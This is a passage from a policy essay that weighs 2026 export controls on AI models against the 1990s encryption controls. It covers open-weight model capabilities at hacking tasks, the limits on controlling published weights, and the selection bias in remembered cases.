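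A popular substitute may also not be equivalent for security purposes. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) suggests that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos at hacking. If he means GLM-5.2, British tests do not support him. The Decoder reports that it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 hacking tasks. Opus 4.6 had been far behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The Decoder also reports that in the joint British and American assessment, the leading American models developed a full exploit in 20 of 41 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and the newer Kimi K3 developed none.

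In the 1990s, foreign encryption was often strong enough to worry the NSA, but few people used it. Chinese models were widely used in the summer of 2026 but lacked the ability that most worried American officials. The availability argument was therefore good evidence that American companies would lose business under a restriction, but weaker evidence that the restriction would achieve nothing.

Before the restriction, though, a senior UK AISI official estimated that open-weight models were only five to seven months behind the frontier, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). If that held, anyone could download the equivalent of April's Mythos Preview by about November. A control on hosted models could give defenders several months to repair their software, whereas the encryption controls had lasted for years.

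### Why open-weight models are closer to 1990s encryption

A developer that publishes its model's weights loses most of the control it would have over a hosted model. It cannot withdraw the copies or see who uses them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove the safeguards. Zimmermann was in the same position with PGP. He asked users to keep it in the country, but he could no more enforce that request than a developer today could enforce a request to leave the filters on.

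The main remaining difference is size. GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.51 terabytes, which would fill about a million floppy disks like the one Philip Karn wanted to export. Someone with a fast connection can still download them in an afternoon, but few people own a computer with enough memory to run the full version. A government that cannot control a published model may still be able to control the chips it runs on, which was not an option with PGP.

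American controls on published weights would also require developers to identify everyone who downloads a model. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that this would destroy the openness that makes such models useful, while thieves and middlemen would still evade the controls. It recommends judging each model before release by how much danger it adds beyond what people can already get. The added danger depends on the user, since a government with its own advanced models gains little from another published one, but a small criminal group may gain a lot.

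A developer's warning is most valuable before it publishes the model's weights, while it can still keep them secret. After publication, anyone can test the model, so officials no longer have to rely on the developer's claims, but they can do much less about what they find.

The supply of Chinese models also depends on the Chinese government. Jamison cites reports that it was considering tighter limits on exports of the country's best models. The government could stop companies from publishing future weights, but anyone who had kept a copy of GLM-5.2 could still use it.

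### The trouble with famous cases

The claim that history has settled the question rests on very few cases. Encryption is one long case in which the same agencies restricted many products for the same reasons, so counting each product separately would overstate the evidence. The 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Brokat, the German company that profited from the encryption controls, took about four years to win half its market, so any foreign company that gains in the same way from the 2026 restriction may not be noticeable yet.

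People also remember controls that caused a fight. Suppose 20 out of 100 export controls fail. If half of the failures become famous, but only one in twenty of the successes, people will remember ten failures and four successes, and think that controls fail 71% of the time instead of 20%. These numbers are invented, but the bias is probably real. Reinsch's list of controls that drove buyers elsewhere has the same limitation, since he chose the examples to illustrate a problem.

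It is unclear what counts as failure. The National Research Council committee believed that the encryption controls had slowed the spread of encryption, as intended, yet the government still backed down. The benefits of ending the controls are also disputed. On the cr.yp.to blog (2024), Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over the controls, criticises a talk that linked Amazon's growth to the relaxation of the rules in 1999. He asks why the growth was not simply due to customers liking convenient shopping, low prices and fast delivery.

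Most of the well-documented cases are also American. The United States had the leading companies in both encryption software and AI, so it had more exports to restrict and more business to lose than almost any other country. Its courts, congressional hearings and newspapers left an unusually full record. China's experience with its own models may differ considerably, and outsiders will probably learn less about it. BIS could assemble a fairer American sample from its licences and is-informed letters, including those nobody complained about, but it keeps most of them confidential.
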